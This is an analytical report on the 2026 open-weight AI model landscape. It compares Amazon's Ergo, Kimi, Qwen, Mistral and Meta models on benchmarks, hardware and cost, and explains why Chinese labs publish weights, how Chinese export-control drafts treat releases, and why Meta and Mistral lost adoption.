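Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's own benchmarks but on only one of the nine public ones, FrontierSWE v2. Amazon considers its own tests the most objective because it kept their data out of training, which is a real advantage. But Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses and built Ergo for this kind of work, so Ergo may do better on them than on the work of a hospital or a law firm. AutomationBench-AA is a safer comparison because an outside organization ran it for every model in the table, and Kimi leads on it by about three points.

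Amazon seems to have tested rival models properly. It gave Kimi 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to Artificial Analysis's 67%, and both gave Inkling 2 Small about 13%. Amazon's choice of rivals is a bigger problem. KIberblick notes that it left out DeepSeek, whose V4.1 Flash was level with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in October.

In independent tests, Ergo leads other American models but trails Kimi by more than it does in Amazon's own tests. KIberblick reports that Ergo scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Kimi scored 47. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo scored 1,108 on the Agent Arena Index, only four points above Inkling 2 Small, and ranks fourth among open models and 32nd overall. EconoTimes adds that Inkling is stronger in general chat.

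Ergo and Inkling 2 Small are the only American open-weight models that solved more than 30% of the tasks in AI SWE. So while American companies may now have the "wide array" of domestic open-weight models that Fried describes for cheap routine work, their choice is narrower for difficult programming. Inkling 2 Small's status also needs checking before anyone plans to use it. Amazon lists it as open-weight, but when Thinking Machines launched it on 5 November, it had only promised to release the weights later.

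Amazon also advertises Ergo as cheaper. An AI SWE task took Ergo 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41, while Kimi needed 21.7 minutes and $1.58. The saving is only about 10%, even though Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, two to three times Amazon's prices. If Amazon calculated with list prices, Ergo must have used roughly two to three times as many tokens per task as Kimi. The cost of a finished task is therefore a better basis for choosing between models than the price per token.

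### Three users

What a user loses by avoiding one country's models depends on where the model will run. The next table gives the best choice for each of three users, measured by score on the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| User | No restriction | Without Chinese models | Without American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on a laptop | Inkling 2 Mini or Qwen3.8 27B, 20 | Inkling 2 Mini, 20 | Qwen3.8 27B, 20 |
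| Coding agent on own servers | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | Ergo, 38 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 |
| Closed services acceptable | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 |

A doctor who drafts letters offline, so that patient data never leaves the machine, can use a small model on a laptop. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) describes an American model that runs on a MacBook and has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its 26 billion weights take up about 13 gigabytes at half a byte each, and it ties with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which is nearly the same size.

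The doctor loses nothing on this index by avoiding Chinese models, but would have to wait longer for results if avoiding American ones. Qwen3.8 27B uses about five times as many active weights as Inkling, and on hosted services it took 38.2 minutes per task, compared with 9.0 for Inkling. The times on a laptop will differ, but Qwen should still be clearly slower. Neither developer charges for running the weights locally, so price matters only if the doctor later moves to a hosted service, where a task costs $0.59 with Inkling and $3.53 with Qwen. Alibaba's newer Qwen4-35B-A3B may narrow the gap in speed, since the "A3B" in its name stands for about 3 billion active weights, but it needs more memory.

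The tie depends on the laptop's memory and on one recent release. Thinking Machines published Inkling 2 Mini only in November, and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scores 6. On a machine with less memory, a Chinese model is hard to replace. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B takes up about 7.5 gigabytes at half a byte per weight and scores 11. It comes from a laboratory that Tsinghua University's language group founded with the company ModelBest. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis found no open-weight model of its size or smaller that does better. MiniCPM5 also scores higher than Qwen3.8 27B (−2 against −6) on a test that deducts points for made-up answers, which may matter more to a doctor than the overall score.

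Someone who wants to avoid both countries' models can try K2 Horizon MoVA 36B, from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. It scores 14, so choosing it means giving up six points. Working offline at all means giving up somewhat more, because OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.15 per task, scores 28.

**A coding agent on the user's own servers.** This use requires data-centre hardware. KIberblick reports that the smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of its B200s. According to LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the model's size is likely to make it difficult to run on a company's premises. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, 2.2 times as much as the smallest Ergo. If the number of chips grows in proportion to size, which is only a rough guide, Kimi needs about nine GB300s.

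A company that excludes Chinese models therefore moves from Kimi to Ergo, losing nine points on the index and 17 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but needing less than half the hardware. In early November, it would have lost at least 15 points on the index. Kimi scored 46 at the time, and Inkling 2 Small scored 31, which Artificial Analysis expected to be the best result for any open-weight model from outside China once Inkling's weights were released. Ergo also has early support problems. Slashdot quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimized the model for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first. As of 2 December, vLLM supported it only in a preliminary version.

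A company that excludes American models can use Kimi without losing any points on the index, if it can afford the servers. If its hardware has room for Ergo but not for Kimi, the best Chinese candidate is probably DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which takes up about 550 gigabytes and scored 32 in October, six points below Ergo. The best open-weight model of that size may well be American, which a comparison of each country's top model doesn't show. The licence could still decide the choice for some companies, because DeepSeek's MIT licence has none of Ergo's conditions. Z.ai and Moonshot both write their own terms.

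If the company rules out models from both countries, it can use Mistral Large 4, which solved 39.4% of the AI SWE tasks, compared with 65.4% for Ergo. K2-Horizon-375B, from the same institute in Abu Dhabi, is another option under the Apache licence. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists its score as 37.8 on an older version of the index, on which GLM-5.3 scored 48.6.

Self-hosting costs more than the free download suggests. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, says that businesses accept the extra cost of running Ergo themselves in order to keep their data. A rough calculation shows how much work it takes to make up for it. Suppose a company rents eight B200 chips at $5 per chip per hour, a price chosen only for illustration:

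8 × $5 × 24 hours × 30 days = $28,800 a month

At Amazon's $1.41 per task, the same money pays for about 20,400 tasks a month, or 680 a day. Since each task takes around 14 minutes, the company would have to keep about seven running at once, day and night, for its own servers to be cheaper. A large software company might do this easily, but a firm with ten programmers working office hours probably won't. If that firm ran its own servers, it would be paying mainly for control over its data.

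**A user who accepts closed services** can ignore hardware and has the widest choice. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the October results, so a user who excludes Chinese models can still choose any of those five. If American models are excluded instead, the top score available drops from 58, for Claude Opus 5.5, to 47, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max is another Chinese option.

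Kimi's price doesn't make up for its lower score. Willison notes that its tokens cost half as much as those of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55. A user who switches from Sol to Kimi therefore gives up eight points without saving anything per token. Sol completed the index's tasks for $1.27 each, compared with $10.04 for Opus at its highest effort setting. Closed models also offer results close to Ergo's at a moderate price. Artificial Analysis measured 35 points for Opus at low effort, at $0.98 per task.

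Speed may be a reason to pay for Ergo as a service anyway. Amazon told Fried that Ergo generates more than 400 tokens per second, over twice as many as models of similar ability, and that a version on new chips reaches 2,200. But a company that has to process its data inside the EU can't use this service yet. KIberblick reports that AWS offers Ergo in Frankfurt only with global routing, which can send a request to data centres anywhere in the world. Such a company would need to host Ergo itself or find another provider in Europe with a contract to offer it.

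## Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but they also publish the weights of their flagships, which lets other companies sell access to the same models. People who study the Chinese industry explain this choice by a shortage of chips, rivalry among the labs, foreign customers' distrust of Chinese services, and encouragement from the state. All four probably play a part. Their relative importance affects how long users can count on new open-weight models from China, and whether it is fair to treat a company's release as an act of the Chinese government.

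### Scarce chips

In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, compares what companies in the two countries spend on AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's major cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was higher, at up to $98 billion, but the four American companies still spent more than three times that.

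A lab needs chips both to train its next model and to run its current one for customers. Moonshot ran short of chips in July 2026 and had to pause new subscriptions days after unveiling Kimi K3. A week after the pause, it published the weights, which let other companies serve the customers it had turned away.

Publishing weights lets outside providers serve a lab's customers, which can free the lab's chips for training. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips and needs 8,000 of them to serve its customers, leaving 2,000 for training. If outside providers take over half of the customers, the lab can train on 6,000 chips, three times as many. It loses those customers' fees, though, unless its licence makes the providers share their revenue. Providers outside China can also run the model on advanced chips that the lab isn't allowed to buy.

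Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that Chinese labs talk about the shortage "all the time". He thinks publishing weights in effect turns other companies' data centres into part of a model's distribution system. The July episode partly supports him, because Moonshot was short of capacity. But Moonshot had already published earlier Kimi models, so the rush of subscribers didn't cause its policy. Chan also doesn't think the chip restrictions fully explain why Chinese developers favour open weights. Amazon and Nvidia publish weights too, though they have plenty of chips.

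### Rivalry among the labs

Chinese labs were publishing weights well before DeepSeek-R1 made them famous in January 2025. They hurried to catch up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many initially built on Meta's open models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. By Luong's count from Epoch AI's database, the total number of open models that Chinese developers had released rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. It passed the total of closed Chinese models in 2023.

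Chinese start-ups saw from DeepSeek's R1 how much an open release could do for an unknown company. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the attention DeepSeek received mattered to firms looking for investors and staff. Luong gives the example of MiniMax, which made its name with widely downloaded models. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising $619 million, and its share price doubled on the first day. Luong takes this as a sign that investors believe in open models as a business, but they may also have been attracted by MiniMax's popular video generator, or simply have wanted AI shares.

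Once one lab gives away a strong model, its rivals have trouble charging for a closed one that is no better. Soon after Moonshot released K3, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports. Yet four months later Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, so the pressure to publish has limits. Alibaba runs its own large cloud business, so it probably needs outside hosts less than Moonshot does.

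### Trust and price

Publishing the weights lets a Chinese developer reach customers who would refuse its hosted service. A hospital in Ohio that would never send patient records to a server in Hangzhou can still run Qwen on its own machines. This addresses only part of such customers' distrust, though. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about open-weight models whose training they can't fully examine.

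American companies use these models. Luong reports that Airbnb runs customer service chatbots on Qwen, and cites a rough estimate by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese base models. That is one investor's impression and seems high for start-ups in general, since closed models account for most AI use. It is also unclear how many of these companies would have refused a closed Chinese service. Moonshot's subscription service was overloaded, which suggests that plenty of people don't mind using a Chinese company's computers, although many of them may have been in China.

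Airbnb's reasons, according to Luong, were low cost and capabilities close to those of leading American models. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored the same on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Luong attributes such prices partly to Chinese consumers being less willing to pay for software. Efficient design also lowers costs. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. American companies say some Chinese labs also saved money by distilling American models.

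Open weights push prices down, because any provider with the hardware can run the model and charge less than its developer. But the price advantage of the top Chinese models has shrunk. In July, Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Kimi K3 cost a third as much as Claude Fable 5. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored higher. Moonshot still published the model's weights, so offering a lower price can't be its only reason for doing so.

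### What the state wants and pays for

China's government supported open-source AI before large language models existed, encouraging open-source platforms in its 2017 AI development plan. Luong traces the same emphasis through the 2021 five-year plan to the "AI+ Initiative", which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The initiative sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. Luong says the underlying aim is to spread AI as widely as possible while depending as little as possible on proprietary foreign technology. Open weights suit both parts of this aim, because a Chinese manufacturer can adapt Qwen to its machines without paying a licence fee, and no American supplier can cut off its access.

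Public funding supports these aims, but little of it seems to reward developers specifically for publishing weights. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI, far less than the billions that Chinese cloud companies spend. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. The government also subsidises customers who use models through an API, which lets software send requests to a developer's service. These electricity and API subsidies would help a closed Chinese model as much as an open one. Cheaper electricity also doesn't solve the chip shortage, since data centres in those three regions were running at only 20–30% of capacity.

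Luong notes that the number of open Chinese models grew more than tenfold between 2022 and 2025, while this support was in place, and that the American number grew less than threefold. But the United States started from a much higher base and added 409 open models while China added 305, so the growth rates are weak evidence that Chinese policy made the difference.

Xi Jinping gave the policy its most prominent endorsement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day Moonshot unveiled K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" and, Krywko reports, to prevent a "new historical injustice in AI". Xinhua made the same case to foreign readers in an article on K3 twelve days later, presenting open Chinese models as affordable technology for poorer countries and closed Western ones as an oligopoly.

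### The two feedback loops

Luong argues that open models give China a growing advantage through two feedback loops. In the first, which involves software, a lab publishes a model, other developers adapt it and publish the results, and the lab and its rivals use what they learn to build better models, which attract more users. For instance, ByteDance took a small Qwen model from Alibaba that interprets images and trained it to describe videos. The new model topped Luong's list of Hugging Face downloads for late 2025. ByteDance didn't have to train a model from scratch, and Alibaba's model gained a new use without extra work by Alibaba.

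The second loop operates in factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer installs a model to inspect its products, cameras on the production line record data, and engineers train the model further on that data. The manufacturer can then use the improved model for more tasks, which produces more data. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where camera data improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

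Small models connect the two loops because a factory can fine-tune one cheaply and run it without the most advanced chips. Luong therefore thinks American export controls, which target the training of the largest models, may not affect the part of the competition that matters most for industry.

There is good evidence that the first loop exists, but its benefits aren't limited to China, since Nvidia and other American developers also build on Chinese models. The second loop is incomplete because a factory that runs Qwen on its own computers doesn't send its data to Alibaba. The data may improve the factory's own copy, but they improve the next Qwen only if the factory shares them. Luong acknowledges that sharing is difficult. Chinese law limits it, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The Guangdong factory saved money,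 which is a reason to use AI, but the savings aren't evidence that its data improved anyone's next model.

The loops also benefit the country more than the company that pays for the training. Alibaba earns nothing when a factory inspects its products better, unless the factory also buys Alibaba's cloud services. So the loops do more to explain why officials like open weights than why a company would give its weights away.

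### State plan or commercial decision

Some people see the releases as a plan to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writes that China spent almost two years "getting the world hooked" on cheap open models. Luong calls the policy "state-directed" and warns that the United States could lose influence over technical standards, but leaves open whether China chose this approach or had to adapt to a lack of chips. Chan and Webster focus more on what the companies gain. Webster also lists benefits for the government, such as goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services, and price pressure on American companies.

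Moonshot's case doesn't show whether the state directs the releases or companies decide for themselves, because Moonshot both gains from publishing and has official approval. Cases where a company and the government want different things would be better evidence. If the state directs the releases, companies would publish even when it costs them money, and there would be orders to publish or grants that depend on it. Companies that decide for themselves would stop publishing once selling access became more profitable, regardless of what Xi recommends.

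Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, four months after Xi's speech, looks like the second kind of behaviour. But Alibaba had taken part in talks with officials that summer about limiting foreign access to advanced models, so it may have been following the government's wishes. Internal records of the decision would help separate the two explanations. Alibaba's next few flagships would also help, particularly if it keeps them closed while officials let Moonshot and DeepSeek publish models of similar strength.

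The Chinese state has power over these companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. In both cases officials were trying to keep people and technology in China, which is different from making companies give technology away. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that when officials considered export limits in July, the industry warned them about tighter controls.

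Publishing weights would also be an odd way to make foreign users dependent on China. A government that wanted to be able to cut them off would prefer them to use a Chinese company's service, because once they had downloaded the weights it could withhold only later versions. The commercial explanation therefore seems to fit the companies' behaviour better, with the state approving of the result and subsidising the industry around it. Evidence that the state ordered companies to publish, or that their funding required it, would be a good reason to reconsider.

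### How the policy could change

Webster warns against reading Xi's speech as a promise that the releases will continue. Xi spoke about openness in the first of four points, and in the second he asked countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". China's main regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and didn't, so officials evidently considered the risks of those models acceptable.

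He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds. Running the best models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars, and anyone who used one to organise a protest would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. Cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more plausible trigger. In July, British and American government testers still rated the offensive cyber abilities of top Chinese models as significantly behind, which may be one reason Beijing hadn't acted, but that reason becomes weaker as the models improve.

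Officials have discussed limits. At a roundtable in May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and, for the most sensitive models, either a ban on publication or a restriction to domestic use. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, describes meetings that the commerce ministry held with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three people familiar with the talks said the talks concerned foreign access to the most advanced models, and two said this included open ones. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

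Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted the kind of control that Washington had over Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work. Later in July, the Financial Times reported that China was considering export controls on AI models, training data and chip designs. Reuters couldn't verify that report, according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*.

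In October the discussions became public policy, though in a milder form. On the 16th, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The ministry's explanation, in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), treats the ways in which a model can reach foreign users quite differently:

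| Route to foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or small model on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| New open release that contains restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Restricted model on other servers abroad | Export licence |
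| Prohibited technology, such as AI-driven generation of malicious code | No export |

The ministry says that automatic licences would let companies export almost as soon as they file, and that it wants to encourage open source. So the draft confirms that Beijing was considering limits, but it doesn't support the fear that China was about to close its models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the public could comment until 15 November, with final rules to follow.

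From 16 October, with immediate effect, companies had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. They must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, according to *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (吴, 2026). This requirement suits a sale to one foreign buyer better than the release of a file that anyone can download.

Still, registration didn't hold companies up for long. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had finished registering by 22 October. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some models it hadn't released yet, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The ministry can therefore learn of a release in advance and have a chance to object. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while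 the draft was still open for comment.

The draft's least certain rules concern hacking. They would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, but a general model good at programming can do some of both. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, could be downloaded while the proposal was pending. If officials decide that a later model counts as prohibited technology, the automatic licence for open releases may not help its developer.

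## Why Meta, Mistral and other developers lost ground

Lambert and Brand divide the time since ChatGPT's release into three periods. In each, one region had more than half of the downloads and new derivatives of open-weight models. Europe led first, entirely because of two Mistral models, followed by the United States with Meta's Llama 3 and then China with DeepSeek and Qwen. Meta and Mistral both published much larger models in October 2026, but by then most new projects had moved to Chinese models.

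### How one default model replaces another

A default model is the one people choose when they have no particular reason to choose another. In January 2024, Mistral 7B was an obvious candidate for a developer who wanted a medical chatbot that ran on a single graphics card. It did better than other models of its size, many tutorials used it, the free programs for running models supported it, and other people had already uploaded derivatives she could start from. If she then uploaded her own medical version, the next developer had one more reason to choose Mistral 7B.

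Researchers strengthen a default model in a similar way. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that when Llama was the best open model, scientists in both the United States and China experimented on it, and their findings could inform later models. He says Qwen now has this role.

Existing users leave slowly because, as Lambert notes, many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. A developer that publishes nothing new for a year therefore loses new projects before it loses existing users. Those projects produce tutorials, tools and derivatives for a rival's model instead, and the developer's next model has to be clearly better to win people back.

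Still, being the default choice gives a developer only weak protection against competitors. Trying another model often takes little more than changing a name in a program's settings, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% two years later.

### Mistral's early lead

Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta, founded Mistral in April 2023 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The company released Mistral 7B that September and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in December, both under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were built on Mistral's models.

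In February 2024 Mistral released its flagship model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. Meta released Llama 3 in April and Llama 3.1, in sizes from 8 to 405 billion parameters, in July. A day after Llama 3.1, Mistral published the weights of Large 2, which had 123 billion parameters and beat the 405-billion Llama on coding and maths in Mistral's own tests. But Large 2's licence covered only research and non-commercial use, as Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2*. A start-up could build a product on Llama 3.1 for free but had to pay Mistral to build one on Large 2.

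Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. The gap between Mistral's mixture-of-experts releases, from a larger Mixtral in April 2024 to Large 3 in December 2025, explains only part of this decline. Mistral published other models during that time, but Lambert and Brand find that they did little for its adoption.

A more permissive licence didn't restore the lead either. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, but it entered sixth among open models on LMArena, which ranks models by having people compare anonymous answers. By spring 2026, OpenAI's few open models had more monthly downloads than all the models Mistral had ever published combined.

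### Llama's decline and Meta's return

Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024, a month after Llama 3.1 came out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) combines four tests from that period into one score. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older closed model that open developers had been trying to match. DeepSeek V3, released that December, scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also came close to GPT-4o, with about a sixth as many parameters as the largest Llama. Chinese models were therefore already better, and sometimes also much cheaper to run, before Meta released Llama 4.

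Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 37.4% in January 2025, the month DeepSeek published R1. By June DeepSeek had up to 75.6%, and by August no Llama model remained in the monthly top ten.

Llama 4, released in April 2025, didn't stop the decline. *Life After Llama* recounts critics' allegations that the model's training data contained answers to benchmark questions, which Meta denied. Meta had also sent LMArena a specially tuned version that ranked far above the one people could download. The models were also too large for many Llama users. The smaller one, Scout, had 109 billion parameters, so people running the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had no Llama 4 model of similar size to upgrade to. In May 2026 that older model was still the most downloaded of its size, and no Llama 4 model made Lambert and Brand's top ten in any size class.

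In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. His group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama, though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would follow. Developers who had built on Llama could keep their copies, but they had reason to worry because nobody was improving the models.

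Meta changed direction again in August. It published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives a more commercial explanation, that Meta was responding to companies that wanted more control over their models as AI became expensive to run. Both motives probably mattered. Meta also has less to lose from free models than a company that sells access to its models, because it earns most of its money from advertising.

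The larger weights followed on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public. Kitson reports that Wang cited both security and performance as reasons for keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert estimates that Muse Spark Open and the American start-up Reflection's Beam roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Excluding those two models, he counts more than 20 Chinese models ahead of the best Western one.

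Neither of Meta's new releases is an obvious successor to the models that made Llama popular. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Muse Glimmer 30B runs on a laptop, but it scores far below the similarly sized Qwen3.8 27B.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral previewed Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on 6 October 2026. It released the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and reinforces the approaches that work. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), a compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 chips.

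Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that the cluster's 10 megawatts were "a fraction of what all the competitors use". The training before the preview took roughly two months, as reported by Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. That makes about 5.6 million chip-hours:

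3,800 chips × 61 days × 24 hours ≈ 5.6 million

凤凰网 reports that Reflection used 10,500 chips for four weeks on Beam's reinforcement learning alone, or about 7.1 million chip-hours. Yet Mistral's Large 4 scored higher than Beam on all four benchmarks given earlier from the Amazon comparison. The chips weren't identical, and counting Mistral's last three weeks would raise its total. Even so, Mistral doesn't seem to have needed more computing than Reflection to build a better model.

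Mistral's claims about Chinese models are harder to accept. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mistral reports 41% for Large 4 and 40% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In Amazon's comparison, GLM leads by 36.9% to 30.1%, possibly because the settings differed. Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. But in a chart in Mistral's own announcement, it scores 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (57%).

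Mistral's charts compare Large 4 with Kimi K3, although Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro six days earlier. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model scores far higher than Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Mistral led downloadable models on that test, it did so for less than a week.

Cost was another weakness. Nolan reports that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral has since made the model's most thorough mode about 50% more efficient, and it now uses 47% fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3.

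A European bank might still choose Large 4 because Mistral operates a service under European law without relying on other digital service providers. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company sells this independence to more than 125 large customers, including Airbus and HSBC, and in September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of over €21 billion. Its licences can also turn large users into customers. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for an earlier model, gives no rights to companies with revenue above $20 million a month. Before the release, Franzen expected Large 4 to have a custom licence too. Such terms bring in money from companies like Airbus, but they make a model less attractive as a default.

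### Why American labs keep their best models closed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that other companies can't copy directly. If they published the weights, an inference provider could sell the same model without having to recover the cost of training it. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on training, expects customers to use 500 trillion tokens, and pays $2 per million tokens to run the model. It has to charge $4 to break even:

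$1 billion ÷ 500 million batches of a million tokens = $2 for training, plus $2 for running = $4

A provider with the same running costs can charge $2.50 and make a profit. Cloutier and colleagues write that one competing provider, Fireworks, was already processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. They also estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. A company with that much revenue at risk would need a strong reason to publish its best weights.

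Selling access also gives a lab information about how people use its models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that agents like Claude Code let closed labs see real tasks and train on users' feedback, which developers who only publish weights can't easily do.

Labs also have safety reasons not to release weights. They can block a dangerous request to their own service or withdraw a model, but they can't recall weights that people have downloaded. For the newest models, safety and profit both favour keeping the weights closed, so it is hard to tell from that decision which matters more to labs. But labs also rarely release the weights of older closed models, even when open models overtook them long ago and releasing them would add little danger. This suggests commercial reasons, such as protecting technical secrets, though a lab may simply see no benefit in the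 work of releasing an old model.

A lab can avoid most of the commercial cost by publishing a weaker model. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters. By late May 2026 the two models had 106 million downloads, while all of Mistral's models together had reached 124 million only that January. Users were evidently willing to switch from an established default to a good American model of a convenient size.

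Among people who modify models, gpt-oss was less successful, and few scientific papers rely on it. OpenAI released only two sizes and no base model (the version not yet trained to act as an assistant), so researchers had less to work with than they do with Qwen.

Nvidia has a different reason to publish. It sells the chips on which most companies run open models, so it can earn money from Nemotron without charging for it. Nemotron models had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, more than Ai2's and IBM's models combined. Qwen had five times as many in February 2026 alone. The data and training recipes that Nvidia publishes with Nemotron may matter more than the model itself, because other developers can use them without adopting it.

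Reflection's founders originally planned to build on other companies' Western open models, expecting strong ones to keep appearing. After DeepSeek V3 came out and no Western developer matched it, they decided to train their own. Their model, Beam, scored about the same as GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE but was well behind GLM-5.3.

### National models

Few publicly backed laboratories in other countries ever had a lead to lose. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi did, briefly. Its Falcon 40B topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models in mid-2023, and that September it published Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total was about:

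6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

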